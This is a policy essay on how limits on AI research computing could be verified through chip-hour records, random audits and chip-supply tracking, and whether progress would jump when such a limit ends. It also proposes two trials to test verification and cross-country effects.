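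### What inspectors and chip records could show

Dean and Larsen would have each company keep a record of every job its chips run, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. A company with 100,000 chips would have to account for 33.6 million chip-hours in each two-week report. If its records covered 30 million and another 2.4 million were idle, the auditor would have to ask about the remaining 1.2 million.

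To discourage companies from relabelling capability research, each report would describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random, in proportion to their computing power, from those the company had not counted as capability research. Suppose 2 percent of the computing power in that pool went to disguised capability research. One report would have a 45 percent chance of including some of it, and four reports together would have a 91 percent chance, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

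Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could get around their basic scheme, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, one that reported using 15 percent for capability research could be using as much as 21 percent. That would be two-fifths more than it reported, but far below the 64 percent in their example without a cap.

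Some American companies already give outsiders access to internal information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own breakdown of how it uses its computing power, which it wants embedded evaluators to monitor. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern would be greater if the inspectors worked for a rival government.

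Company records also don't cover undeclared data centres. To find them, governments would need to know where the chips went. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI relies on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage. A few manufacturers could report their sales, and inspectors could check that the chips were where the buyers said. This would work less well for chips that a government makes at home and does not report.

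Even a complete record of the largest training runs would miss some progress. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining used 90 to 99 percent of all training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now gain much more from later training and from data that other models produce. Small experiments are even harder to detect.

Verification also has to start quickly. The California bill's cap on research computing would start in April 2027, but independent checks of the companies' figures would start only in October 2028. Lifland and colleagues support the bill but object to this 18-month gap, which is longer than the delay they hope the bill will produce.

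### Would progress jump when the limit ended?

If developers keep buying chips and developing ideas during a pause, they might make up the lost progress as soon as the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for such a jump. First, the limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it. Second, progress must be able to catch up with where it would have been without the limit.

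If the largest training run a company can afford grows 2.8-fold each year and a government freezes the size of runs for two years, the company can train with almost eight times as much computation as before as soon as the freeze ends. If the limit had risen by half each year instead, the final jump would be about 3.5-fold. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends limits that rise gradually, partly because nobody can predict when a pause would be most useful. A pause that starts and ends too early might gain no time when it matters, or even lose some.

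Ideas may accumulate more slowly than chips, because researchers need computing power to test them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in methods depends on such experiments. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. If so, a cap on research computing would leave fewer untested ideas at the end than a ban on large training runs would. But a shortage of computing power could lead researchers to find more efficient methods, which they could later use on a much larger scale. The model also excludes AI improving itself through better software alone, which is what many supporters of a slowdown fear most.

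Even if capabilities jump when a pause ends, a company that used the time to improve its monitoring and test its safeguards would be safer than one that had never stopped. An eightfold rise in capabilities, in computing terms, would still be risky if nobody had tested the models in between, so the way a limit ends matters as much as its length.

### Two tests that would help settle it

The first test is whether inspectors can catch cheating in time. The US and China could each run hidden training jobs in a data centre open to the other's inspectors, using old models so that neither side risked revealing secrets. The trial should record how long the inspectors took as well as how many jobs they found, because discovering a secret run after a year would not protect a country with a lead of a few months.

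The second test is whether slowing down in one country slows another. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company pause on its own, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume if others do not follow. This would show how rivals respond without committing the company to fall behind permanently. But testing whether American restraint also slows China would probably require most of the leading US developers to pause, because Chinese companies could otherwise learn from those that continued.

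Suppose American models were eight months ahead and the US then slowed down by six months. If the lead shrank to two months, China would have continued at full speed, but if it shrank only to five, the slowdown would have delayed China by three months as well. To measure this, researchers would need to test both countries' models on the same private problems before and after the slowdown, and allow for changes in China's supply of chips. Anthropic's training delay is too short for such a test, because an effect of two or three days would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in release dates.
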